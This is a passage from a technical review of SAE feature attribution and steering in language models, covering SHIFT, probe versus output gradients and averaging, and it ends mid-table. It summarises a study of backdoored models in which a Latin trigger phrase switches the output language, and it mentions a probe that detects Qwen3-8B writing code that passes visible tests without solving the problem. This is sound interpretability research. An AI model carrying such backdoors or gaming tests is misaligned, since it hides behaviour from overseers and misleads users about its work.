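In an older experiment, from 2024, Marks and colleagues used attribution to remove an unwanted concept. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses based on short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by recognizing either profession or gender. They wanted to remove its reliance on gender without using any examples of male nurses or female professors.

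Their method, SHIFT, first gives each feature an attribution score, using the classifier's log-probability of the correct label as the target quantity. They computed the scores with ten-step integrated gradients instead of a single gradient. This produced a list of 67 features. They then looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it affected, judged 55 of the features to be irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero.

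They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives accuracy in percent. Gender accuracy should be close to 50%, which is chance. The last column is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
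| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT removed most of the reliance on gender. Its overall accuracy matched that of ablating 55 features chosen with gender labels, and its accuracy on the worst group was higher.

Attribution alone couldn't have separated gender features from profession features, because the two always matched in the training data and a feature about either could score high. Attribution made the list short enough for a person to read, and a person then chose which features to remove. Marks and colleagues didn't compare their list with one chosen by activation or at random, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the gradients helped.

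The task may also have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that ablating only the 10 features closest to the input words gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when ablating only the other 45. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, without using an SAE, gave 93.7% and 89.2% for a classifier on an earlier layer.

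Deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, while SHIFT could in principle reveal it. But the result is weak evidence about concepts that don't depend on a few obvious words. The critique is of the dataset, not the method.

### High attribution without control

A feature can have a high attribution score and still be useless for steering. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a specific phrase triggers. One Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. The change of language is easy to measure, so the experiments can separate features that detect the trigger from features that control the behavior.

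They chose features by how reliably each one was active on the trigger and inactive on other text. Many detected the trigger almost perfectly. In layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter model, SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks had features that detected the French trigger perfectly. But steering with the chosen features produced French at most 2% of the time, and ablating them had almost no effect.

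An SAE on the residual stream in the same layer did much better. Steering with one of its features produced French for 89% of ordinary English prompts. Ablating the selected features reduced the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%.

Ablating the features selected for German in that SAE reduced German after the trigger from 92% to 0%, but steering with them never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the models saw much less German than French in training. Gradient times activation estimates the effect of removing a feature, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't have predicted that steering would fail.

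They also calculated gradient times activation for the French features, taking the gradient of the logits of French tokens minus those of common English ones. They called a feature a "driver" if its absolute score was among the top 20 on at least half of 50 prompts. Of 130 features from two models, 105 were drivers. But in most layers of the smaller model, steering produced French no more than 4% of the time.

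The clearest mismatch was in layer 31, the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. Three features qualified as drivers and were in the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. Steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time. Ablating all three left the rate of French after the trigger about the same, at 77% compared with 71% without ablation.

Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect an output language that the model has already determined. By the last layer, the activation vector contains many signs that the next word will be French. A feature can contribute to the logits of French words, and so get a high score, without being necessary for the model to write French.

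Their definition of a driver is also quite weak. They trained these SAEs to have about one active feature per token. Inactive features score zero, so when fewer than 20 features are active, nearly every active feature makes the top 20, even if its score is tiny. Being labeled a driver therefore means little more than that a feature was often active at the end of the prompt. The layer-31 case is a good reason not to rely on ranks alone, but it doesn't show that features with large scores steer badly. Antoun and colleagues also chose all the candidates by detection, so they didn't test whether attribution would have found better ones.

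### Which comparisons had controls

A control that ranks features by activation shows whether the gradient improves on a simpler ranking, and a control that picks features at random shows how much steering with an arbitrary feature changes the output.

| Study | Measure of success | Activation-based control | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Final-layer probe | Yes, correlation with the label | No |
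| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | GPT-5's grades of new text | Yes, difference between two models | Yes |
| *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* | Refusals, distance along the refusal direction | No | Yes, for the distance only |
| Shu and colleagues | Answers to another question | Yes, average activation | No, lowest-scoring features instead |
| Marks and colleagues | Classifier accuracy | No | No, features chosen with gender labels instead |
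| Antoun and colleagues | Language of new text | Detection chose all the candidates | No |

A random control would be especially useful for Mueller and colleagues' experiment, because setting any feature to five times its maximum could disturb the later layers enough to change several logits. If steering random features by the same distance had similar side effects, the low selectivity would be partly due to strong steering in general. If the side effects were much smaller, the chosen features would be tied to several concepts.

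### Trading strength for selectivity

A stronger feature isn't necessarily worse than a more selective one, because the researcher can reduce its steering strength. A fair comparison would adjust the steering strength until both features produce the intended effect to the same degree, and then compare their side effects.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, made this kind of comparison in an image model that divides an image into patches and combines their information in a single summary token. They tried two ways of changing the patches to strengthen a feature of the summary token. One pushed the patches along the full gradient. The other ranked the patches' SAE features by the absolute value of gradient times activation, took the top ones and pushed along a weighted combination of their decoder directions. Both pushes had the same total size at each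 strength.

They turned the changed activations back into an image, ran the model on that image and measured the summary token's features again. The full gradient worked only for pushes up to 1% of the size of the original activations. Beyond that, the images began to break down and the intended effect weakened. With the selected features, the effect kept growing until the push reached about 20%, and its peak was higher.

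To compare selectivity, Gu and colleagues used a strength of 1% for the full gradient and 3% for the selected features, which gave roughly the same intended effect. Combinations of 32 or more features had fewer side effects relative to their intended effect than the full gradient did. Smaller combinations were less selective. In one example, the highest-scoring feature mainly indicated whether an object was present, which matters for many different features of the summary token.

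The results come from images, and steering combined many features instead of one. Still, they suggest that Mueller and colleagues' top features may have had large side effects because some of them support the model's processing in general.

Using several features might help in language models too. Mueller and colleagues found that for most of their SAEs, probes got only slightly better at detecting a concept when given more than about 10 features. If producing a concept also depends on several features, pushing each of them a little may work better than pushing one very hard.

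To find a feature that changes only one concept, a researcher could run a separate backward pass from each concept's probe, which would estimate every feature's effect on every concept in the dataset. The researcher could then choose a feature with a high score for the past tense and scores close to zero for voice, sentiment and domain. This would take more computation than scoring features for one concept, but far less than steering with each feature. It would detect side effects only on concepts that have a probe, so a change such as more aggressive writing could go unnoticed.

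## Does it matter whether the gradient comes from a probe or from the model's own output?

Backpropagation can start from any number that depends on the SAE's features. Mueller and colleagues start from a probe on the final layer, while Dupre la Tour and Mossing start from the log-loss of an answer. The choice matters because a model can represent a concept in its activations without using it in its output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a linear probe with the model's own Yes/No answer in the same forward pass. It finds that models can encode which of two things causes the other without expressing it in their answers.

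### Where the gradient starts

When a feature's activation rises slightly, the final-layer vector moves along *J d_i*, where *d_i* is the feature's decoder direction and the matrix *J* holds the derivatives of the final-layer vector with respect to the vector at the SAE's layer. For a single token, the possible gradients are:

| Target quantity | Gradient for feature *i* | What a large gradient shows |
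|---|---|---|
| Logit of a probe on the SAE's own layer | *w* · *d_i* | The decoder direction lines up with the probe's weights |
| Logit of a probe on the final layer | *w_L* · (*J d_i*) | The feature changes what the probe detects at the end of the model |
| Difference between the logits of two answers | *u* · (*J d_i*) | The feature makes one answer more likely relative to the other |

The two probes have weights *w* and *w_L*. The vector *u* is the gradient of the answer difference with respect to the final-layer vector, so it comes from how the model itself converts that vector into token scores.

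The gradient of a same-layer probe can't show whether later layers respond to the feature. The gradient of a final-layer probe can, but because that probe is trained to separate labelled sentences rather than to match how the model chooses its next word, a feature could raise the probe's logit and hardly affect that choice.

Taking the gradient from the model's own output avoids this problem but ties the score to particular words. For example, the gradient of the difference between the "True" and "False" logits could pick out features that favor the word "True" whether or not a statement is true.

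### Probe weights that cancel noise

A probe can give a large weight to something that has no connection to its concept. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why, using classifiers of brain recordings. Suppose one sensor records a signal of interest *s* plus interference *d* from the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat:

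$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best classifier subtracts the second sensor's reading from the first's, because *x₁* − *x₂* = *s*. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equally large, even though the second sensor records nothing about the signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

A channel that only cancels noise can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two conditions differ on average in the first channel but not in the second, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

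The same thing can happen with SAE features. Here is an invented case in which a probe detects the past tense from two features, with the formula *z* = *f₁* + *f₂* − 2.5:

| Sentence | Past tense | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Probe's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | No | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | No | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average | | 1 | 1.5 | |

Feature 2 averages 1.5 with or without the past tense, so it can't detect the past tense by itself. The probe uses it to cancel something else that feature 1 also responds to. Both gradients are 1, so gradient times activation averages 1 for feature 1 and 1.5 for feature 2, and the procedure selects feature 2.

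Whether that is a mistake depends on the model. If the later layers use only feature 1 to determine the tense, steering with feature 2 raises the probe's logit without changing the text. If they add the two features together, as the probe does, steering with feature 2 changes the tense. The probe's weights are the same in both cases, but the gradient of the model's output differs.

Haufe and colleagues recover the channels that carry a signal by multiplying the classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of the data:

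$$a \propto \Sigma_x w$$

They call *w* a filter and *a* an activation pattern. The pattern is (1, 0) in the heartbeat example and proportional to (1, 0) for the two features in the table. It shows where a concept appears in the data, but doesn't prove that the model uses the concept there.

### Filters and patterns in language models

The direction that detects a concept best is usually not the one that steers best, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They tested a continuous family of directions in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters:

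$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Δ*μ* is the difference between the average activation vectors with and without the concept, Σ_*W* is the covariance within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a filter that suppresses noise, and a very large λ gives the pattern, Δ*μ*. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so no direction could do better just because it disturbed the model more.

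For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to Δ*μ* than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact direction that steered best varied more. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27% to 56% more strongly than Δ*μ*, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matching texts.

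These experiments steer with whole directions rather than SAE features, and the probes come from a formula rather than training. The results still give a reason to doubt ranking features by *w* · *d_i*, which favors features that point the same way as the filter.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly the model's output responds to small pushes in different directions. The response was concentrated in a few dozen directions out of several thousand, and those directions changed with the text. Linear probe directions had only about 38% more effect than random ones, while differences between averages had about 90% more.

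### A truth probe and the model's answer

Tiwari and colleagues compared using their same-layer truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to rank features with using the model's own output. They told the model to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements to label "True" or "False". The probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features first by the size of *w* · *d_i*, then by the average size of the gradient of the difference between the "True" and "False" logits. Neither ranking multiplied the gradient by the activation.

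The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. Chance would give 0.6 shared features in the top 100, so the rankings are related, but the overlap is small and the rank correlation is only 0.10.

They then set groups of features to zero and counted how often the answer changed. Zeroing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and zeroing 54 flipped 27%. Zeroing an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and zeroing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips don't come from broken output.

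As a held-out check, Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half. The flip rates were 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The order is the same, but the gap between shared and probe-only features is much narrower.

Another comparison puts 16 features in every set:

| Features set to zero | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's own score |
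|---|---|---|
| Chosen with the probe and activations | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Highest by alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest by output gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Features that lined up best with the probe changed the probe's score more than the shared features did, but flipped only half as many answers. They also removed more of the activation vector, 13.9% of its length compared with 5.7%, so a bigger disturbance doesn't explain why the shared features flipped more answers.

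Ranking features by the output gradient alone did no better than using the probe alone. The output-gradient ranking ignored activations, and ablating an inactive feature has no effect, however large its gradient.

Tiwari and colleagues found the best set without using the output gradient, by looking for a small number of features whose contributions *f_i* (*w* · *d_i*) together reproduced the probe's score. For a same-layer probe, each contribution is the gradient times activation. Taking activations into account nearly tripled the flip rate, to almost the 18.1% they got by removing the entire probe direction.

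The experiment therefore shows that probe weights alone are a poor guide to which features to steer, but it does not show that a probe is a worse target than the model's output. Testing that would require multiplying gradient by activation for both targets, and Tiwari and colleagues did not rank features by output gradient times activation. Their main results also come from one model, one layer and one task.

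The flips also show the weakness of using two words as the target. In a run with 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features supported the answer "True", and removing them did not make the model more honest.

The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features ablated and fell to 10% with 126, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Both rankings use absolute values, so they can mix features that help an answer with features that hurt it. Mueller and colleagues' signed score would separate the two.

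A second probe detects code that Qwen3-8B has written to pass visible tests without solving the problem. It shows what can happen when an SAE fails to capture a concept. The SAE's reconstruction kept 26% of the probe's margin, and the rest was in the reconstruction error. Ablating 50 features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on reconstructed vectors but only 2.1% on the real ones.

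### What ordinary text leaves undetermined

More examples or a better statistic might seem to solve the problem with probes. Guo and colleagues prove that in general they can't. Let *H* be the model's activations on a prompt and *F*(*H*) its output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(*H*) to the activations. Its average first-order effect is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = E\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big]$$

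For ablation at a single token, the edit is −*f_i d_i*, so α is the average gradient times activation with its sign reversed.

Now let *V* be the set of all directions that combine differences between the observed activation vectors. Choose a vector *ζ* perpendicular to all of them, and an observed vector *x₁*, and define another possible output function:

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_1)$$

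The added term is zero for every observed vector, so *F* and *F_ζ* agree on all the data and give the same correlations, probe weights and test statistics. But the effect of the intervention differs between them by *ū* · *ζ*, where *ū* is the average edit. If *ū* points even slightly outside *V*, *ζ* can be chosen to produce any effect, positive or negative.

The functions *f₁* and *f₁* − 3(*f₁* − *f₂*), compared earlier for features whose activations are always equal, differ in this way, with *ζ* = (−3, 3).

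The proof extends Anders and colleagues' argument about classifiers that agree on realistic images. It assumes that the true output function could be any member of a flexible family. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside *V*. This is unsurprising because each group contained at most eleven prompts, while the vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.

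The limit doesn't apply to a researcher who has the model itself, because backpropagation computes ∇*F* directly.

### Three sources of error

Guo and colleagues also calculate why a probe's prediction differs from α. Their probe is a linear regression. It predicts the model's output from one number, the projection of the last token's vector onto a decoder direction. Multiplying its slope by the average change in that number gives a predicted effect, *ρ*. The difference is exactly

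$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

with

$$s = u'\cdot\big[\mathrm{cov}(H,Y) - \Sigma_H\gamma\big], \quad c = (v - \bar{u})\cdot\gamma, \quad e = E\big[(\Delta(H) - \bar{u})\cdot(\nabla F(H) - \gamma)\big]$$

Here *γ* is the average gradient, *Y* is the output the probe predicts, and Σ_*H* is the covariance of the activations. The vector *u′* is the direction the probe reads, scaled by the size of the edit and the variance of the probe's input. The vector *v* = Σ_*H* *u′* is the corresponding activation pattern, as Haufe and colleagues define it.

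The first term, *s*, compares the slope across prompts with the average slope at each prompt. The second, *c*, appears when activations that normally change together do not change together in the intervention. The third, *e*, appears when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. Guo and colleagues give a small example of each:

| Term | Observed activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction, *ρ* | First-order effect, *α* |
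|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | −1 and 1 | *x*³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *c* | Two values that are always equal | *x₂* | Add 1 to *x₁* | 1 | 0 |
| *e* | 0 and 2 | *x*²/4 | Set to zero | −0.5 | −1 |

In the first row, a line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve's slope is 3 at both points. In the second row, the output rises with *x₁* in the data only because *x₂* rises too. In the third row, the probe multiplies the average activation of 1 by the average slope of 0.5, although the slope is 1 in the only example that has any activation to remove. The third term is always zero for steering by a fixed amount.

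The formula measures the distance from the gradient's estimate, not from the real effect. In the third row, setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 1 in one example and by 0 in the other. The average change is −0.5, exactly as the probe predicts, while the gradient's estimate is wrong.

### Predicted and measured effects

In real models, the gradient was a much better predictor. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE at a middle layer, on eleven tasks that included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They ablated single features on held-out prompts and compared the changes in the correct answer's log-probability with both predictions. The first two columns of numbers give the share of nonzero effects whose sign each method predicted correctly, and the last two give the average correlation within a task.

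| Model | Sign, gradient | Sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's sign predictions appear less accurate than chance because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. A probe that reads only the last token always predicts zero for features that are inactive at that token.

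Averaging over positions removes most of this blind spot, but probes on averaged inputs still disagreed with the gradient's sign for 16% to 54% of features and overstated the effects.

The probe's slopes were also far too large. Among features chosen for their large slopes, the typical slope was about 130 to 400 times the effect measured by steering each feature slightly.

### Choosing the strongest feature

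Guo and colleagues next checked how often each method's first choice was the feature with the largest measured steering effect. They had 28 combinations of model and task, each with a list of candidate features from FDFI, a statistical measure of feature importance. The table shows the number of successes for each method. Choosing a candidate at random would succeed 3.3 times on average.

| Amount added or subtracted | Gradient | Probe's slope | FDFI |
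|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| The feature's maximum activation | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| Twice the maximum | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Five times the maximum | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The gradient's advantage nearly disappears at five times the maximum activation, the multiple that Mueller and colleagues used. At that strength, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half its size for 65% to 74% of the FDFI candidates, compared with 4% to 24% at one times the maximum. Guo and colleagues added and subtracted these amounts at the last token, while Mueller and colleagues set the activation to a multiple of its maximum. Despite this difference, the result is a strong reason to test several top features at the intended strength.

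Choosing features by gradient worked better for ablation. On held-out prompts, sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope in all 28 combinations. They beat sets chosen by the difference between group averages in 24 of the 28 and FDFI's sets in 23, although the advantage over FDFI could be due to which tasks were included.

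This test gives higher scores to larger changes in the answer's log-probability, in either direction, and the gradient sets were chosen to produce such changes. It doesn't measure whether an intervention improves the text or changes only one concept.

### Which results apply to a final-layer probe

The probes in Tiwari et al. and Guo et al. read the SAE's own layer, and the gradients come from the model's own output. Mueller et al. combine the two methods by running a gradient from a final-layer probe back to a middle-layer SAE. Neither of the other papers tested this, so only some of the criticism applies to it.

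The effect of a feature on the final vector, *J d_i*, comes from the model itself, so Guo and colleagues' proof doesn't cast doubt on it. But the weights *w_L* come from ordinary text. Suppose *ζ* is perpendicular to all the differences between the final-layer vectors in the probe's training data. Adding *ζ* to the weights and adjusting the constant leaves every training prediction unchanged, but it changes the gradient for feature *i* by

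$$\zeta\cdot(J\,d_i)$$

If the sentences are varied enough, there may be no direction exactly perpendicular to all those differences. But regularization, a penalty on large weights, still largely determines the probe's weights in directions where the final vectors hardly vary.

Tiwari and colleagues found that this can matter a lot when they tried logistic regression, the type of probe that Mueller and colleagues use. Training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher whatever the penalty, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed so much that, under the strongest penalty, only 7% of the features on either list were on both. They therefore left this probe out of their main analysis. They ran this test at the SAE's own layer, but the same instability could affect *w_L*. A researcher can check by training several final-layer probes and comparing the features they select.

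A final-layer probe can also behave much like a same-layer probe if the part of its gradient that comes directly through the skip connections, *w_L* · *d_i*, is much larger than the rest.

Otherwise, features that the later layers barely respond to should get low scores, which removes one reason same-layer alignment fails. But a high score doesn't guarantee an effect on the next word. Shafran and Geva tested layers up to about 95% of the way through four models. The effective number of directions that influence the output grew with depth, from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97, still a small fraction of the several thousand available. A late probe could easily have weights outside those directions.

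Shafran and Geva address this by training the probe only within the directions to which the output is most sensitive. These "causal probes" detected concepts about 3% less accurately, but steering with them was 17% to 118% more effective, depending on the model. Shafran and Geva steered with the probe's direction itself, so nobody has yet shown that such a probe would also select better SAE features.

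### Using the output for an open-ended concept

Taking the gradient from the output is easy when the answer is "True" or "False". The past tense has no single answer token. Shafran and Geva instead collect tokens that appear in text written to express a concept and never in their neutral text, and add up their probabilities. If *r* is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, the first-order effect of a small push *v* on the total is

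$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\,Jv)$$

In this formula, *J* gives the change in the token logits, and the standard deviations and the correlation both weight each token by its probability *p*. The first factor measures how much the push changes the output, and the last measures whether the push favors the concept's tokens over others.

The middle factor depends only on the text. If the concept's tokens have a total probability *m*, this factor equals √(*m*(1 − *m*)), which is 0.5 when *m* is 0.5 and about 0.1 when *m* is 0.01. A feature can therefore score poorly just because the concept's tokens are unlikely in that example. Using the log-odds of *m* as the target would reduce this problem, for the same reason that a probe's logit is a better target than its probability.

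A feature may also affect words several tokens later without changing the next one. Shafran and Geva account for this by summing its effects over later positions. A probe that reads only one token's final vector would miss these later effects, because that vector determines only the next token's probabilities.

A researcher could use both targets with one extra backward pass per example and look for features that score well on both. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, features near the top of both rankings flipped about twice as many answers as the top features of either ranking alone.

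## What does averaging across examples gain and lose?

Each example produces its own ranking of the features, whichever target the gradient comes from. Averaging the scores across examples gives one ranking for the whole concept.

An SAE feature has the same decoder direction in every sentence and usually responds to the same kind of text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing give this as the reason they can average attribution over tokens and prompts. Baehrens and colleagues could likewise average gradients over thousands of chemical compounds because each input counted the same substructure in every compound. Averaging saliency maps over different photographs would make little sense, because the pixel in row 40, column 60 might show a dog's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next. Its average would mostly reflect where photographers place their subjects.

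A feature's gradient still depends on the rest of the sentence, so its score can vary a lot from one example to the next.

### Less noise

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 Small for connections between components rather than SAE features. Across prompts, the standard deviation of the exact effect of changing a connection was about half the mean. For gradient estimates of the same effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

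Averaging over *N* independent examples divides the standard deviation of a feature's score by √*N*. Suppose two features have true average scores of 1 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 1 across examples. The weaker feature gets the higher measured average about 24% of the time with 100 examples, and about 1% of the time with 1,000. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that are in the same direction in every example, such as the zero score of a feature that is always saturated.

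Méloux and colleagues tested how much a selection depends on the particular examples by drawing 100 new datasets from the original one, sampling with replacement, and repeating the selection on each. On average, two selections shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either, below the 80% that the team tentatively suggests as a minimum for calling a result stable. The same check takes almost no compute for a feature ranking, because a researcher can resample the stored scores without running the model again and count how often the same feature comes first.

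They also suggest replacing the mean with a more robust statistic. The median, a common choice, would work badly for SAE features, because any feature that scores zero on more than half of the examples would have a median of zero.

### Opposite signs and rare features

An average can hide very different patterns of scores. Here are three invented features:

| Scores across examples | Signed average | Average of absolute values | Average where active |
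|---|---|---|---|
| A: +3 in half, −3 in half | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B: 5 in a tenth, inactive in the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| C: 0.6 in all | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The signed average puts C first, the absolute average puts A first, and the average over active examples puts B first.

Feature A's average of zero is reasonable if the goal is to find one feature that raises the logit in any sentence, since removing A would lower the logit in half of the examples and raise it in the other half. But the average also hides the fact that A affects the logit in every example. If A raises the past-tense logit in active sentences and lowers it in passive ones, a researcher could still steer with it in opposite directions in the two cases.

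Kramár and colleagues measure this loss with a cancellation ratio:

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_n I_n\right|}{\sum_n |I_n|}$$

*I_n* is the effect of changing a component in example *n*. The ratio is 1 for feature A and 0 for B and C. They found that effects often cancel across prompts, so they take absolute values before averaging. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) instead averages the signed scores of SAE features and then ranks them by absolute value, which would still give feature A a score of zero.

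Taking absolute values before averaging loses the sign that steering needs and also stops noise from cancelling. If a feature's scores are pure noise, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, their absolute values average about 0.8 however many examples there are, which would put the feature ahead of C. The signed average of the same noise typically shrinks to about 0.1 with 100 examples.

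Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the signs and filtered out unstable scores. Across ten samples of the data, 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 and 6.5% in a small Qwen model had positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others. The researchers kept only connections whose average score stayed clearly on one side of zero when they resampled the data. This improved results in all six validation tests on the MIB measure that rewards positive contributions. The filter is more lenient than its 95% confidence level suggests, because it divides the standard deviation across resamples by √10, even though that standard deviation already estimates the uncertainty of the average. A stable average also doesn't guarantee a consistent effect. A feature that scores +4 in half of the examples and −2 in the rest has a stable average of 1 in a large dataset.

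Scores can also cancel between tokens in one sentence, as *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that this cancellation removed 7% to 13% of the total absolute attribution in five models. It is correct when estimating the effect of removing a feature from the whole sentence, but it can hide a feature that would be useful at particular tokens.

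Feature B shows the effect of frequency. A feature's average score is the share of examples in which it is active, multiplied by its average score in those examples. A feature for irregular past-tense verbs could rank below a weaker feature that is active in every sentence. B's average is also less certain. In about 20% of random samples of 100 examples, B would be active in 13 or more, which would lift its average above C's.

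Averaging only over the examples where a feature is active could rank a feature first because of a single high score. To avoid this, a researcher can require a minimum number of active examples and look at both how often the feature is active and its average score when it is.

### Examples with and without the concept

The choice of examples also affects the ranking. Mueller and colleagues average "across examples" without specifying whether these include sentences that lack the concept. Suppose the probe detects the past tense, and three features have these average scores:

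| Feature | Past-tense sentences | Present-tense sentences | Both together | Past minus present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Active in all sentences | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Present tense | 0 | −4 | −2 | 4 |

When scores are averaged over equal numbers of past- and present-tense sentences, the feature that is always active ranks highest. When they are averaged over past-tense sentences alone, the past-tense feature ranks highest, but only by a small margin. Subtracting the present-tense average from the past-tense average removes the always-active feature entirely.

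Subtraction also gives the present-tense feature a score of 4 because its absence raises the past-tense logit, but amplifying the feature would lower that logit. A researcher who plans to amplify the highest-scoring feature should therefore also require a positive average score in the past-tense sentences.

The two sets of sentences should match in everything except the concept. If the past-tense sentences are mostly about history and the present-tense ones about science, the difference will include features for both subjects. Pairs such as "the dragon damaged the land" and "the dragon damages the land" avoid this. When a feature has the same gradient *g* in both sentences of a pair, the difference between its scores is

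$$g f^{+} - g f^{-} = g\,(f^{+} - f^{-})$$

where *f*⁺ and *f*⁻ are its activations with and without the concept. This is the attribution patching formula, with the matched sentence as the baseline.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing expected that subtracting the scores for paired answers would reduce the influence of whatever the answers share. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the same comparison between positive and negative examples without gradients, using only feature activations, so it may pick features that detect the concept but don't influence the output.

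### Examples that use different mechanisms

Using a single ranking for a concept also means assuming that the model handles the concept in much the same way in every example. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by making variants of the same task, such as active and passive voice versions. For each variant, they selected the connections with the highest average attribution, then checked whether these could account for the model's behavior on another variant. This worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

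Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found an even sharper split in GPT-2 Small, where sentence templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups whose important connections hardly overlapped. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models may be inherently hard to steer, because nobody can test every way of phrasing a task. The evidence is mixed, however. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing the prompts changed the selected connections less than resampling did, with an average overlap of about 80%.

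Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by their attribution scores before averaging. For steering, this could select one feature for the past tense in active sentences and another for it in passive sentences. They tested the method on connections and didn't use it to choose SAE features or steer.

### Comparing averaged scores with steering

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared averaged attribution scores with the effects of changing SAE features. They used GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7, and texts from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative.

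They trained two sentiment probes on the feature activations at each sentence's last token: a linear probe with 76% accuracy and a small nonlinear network with 32 hidden units and 74% accuracy. They tested 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences.

They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the difference between a feature's activation and its average in 100 background sentences. They averaged these scores over 2,000 other sentences. They then steered with each feature by raising it at the last token by about half its typical activation, and measured the change in the model's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

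For the nonlinear probe, the three methods agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the steering effects:

| Probe and score | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with the signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all three methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
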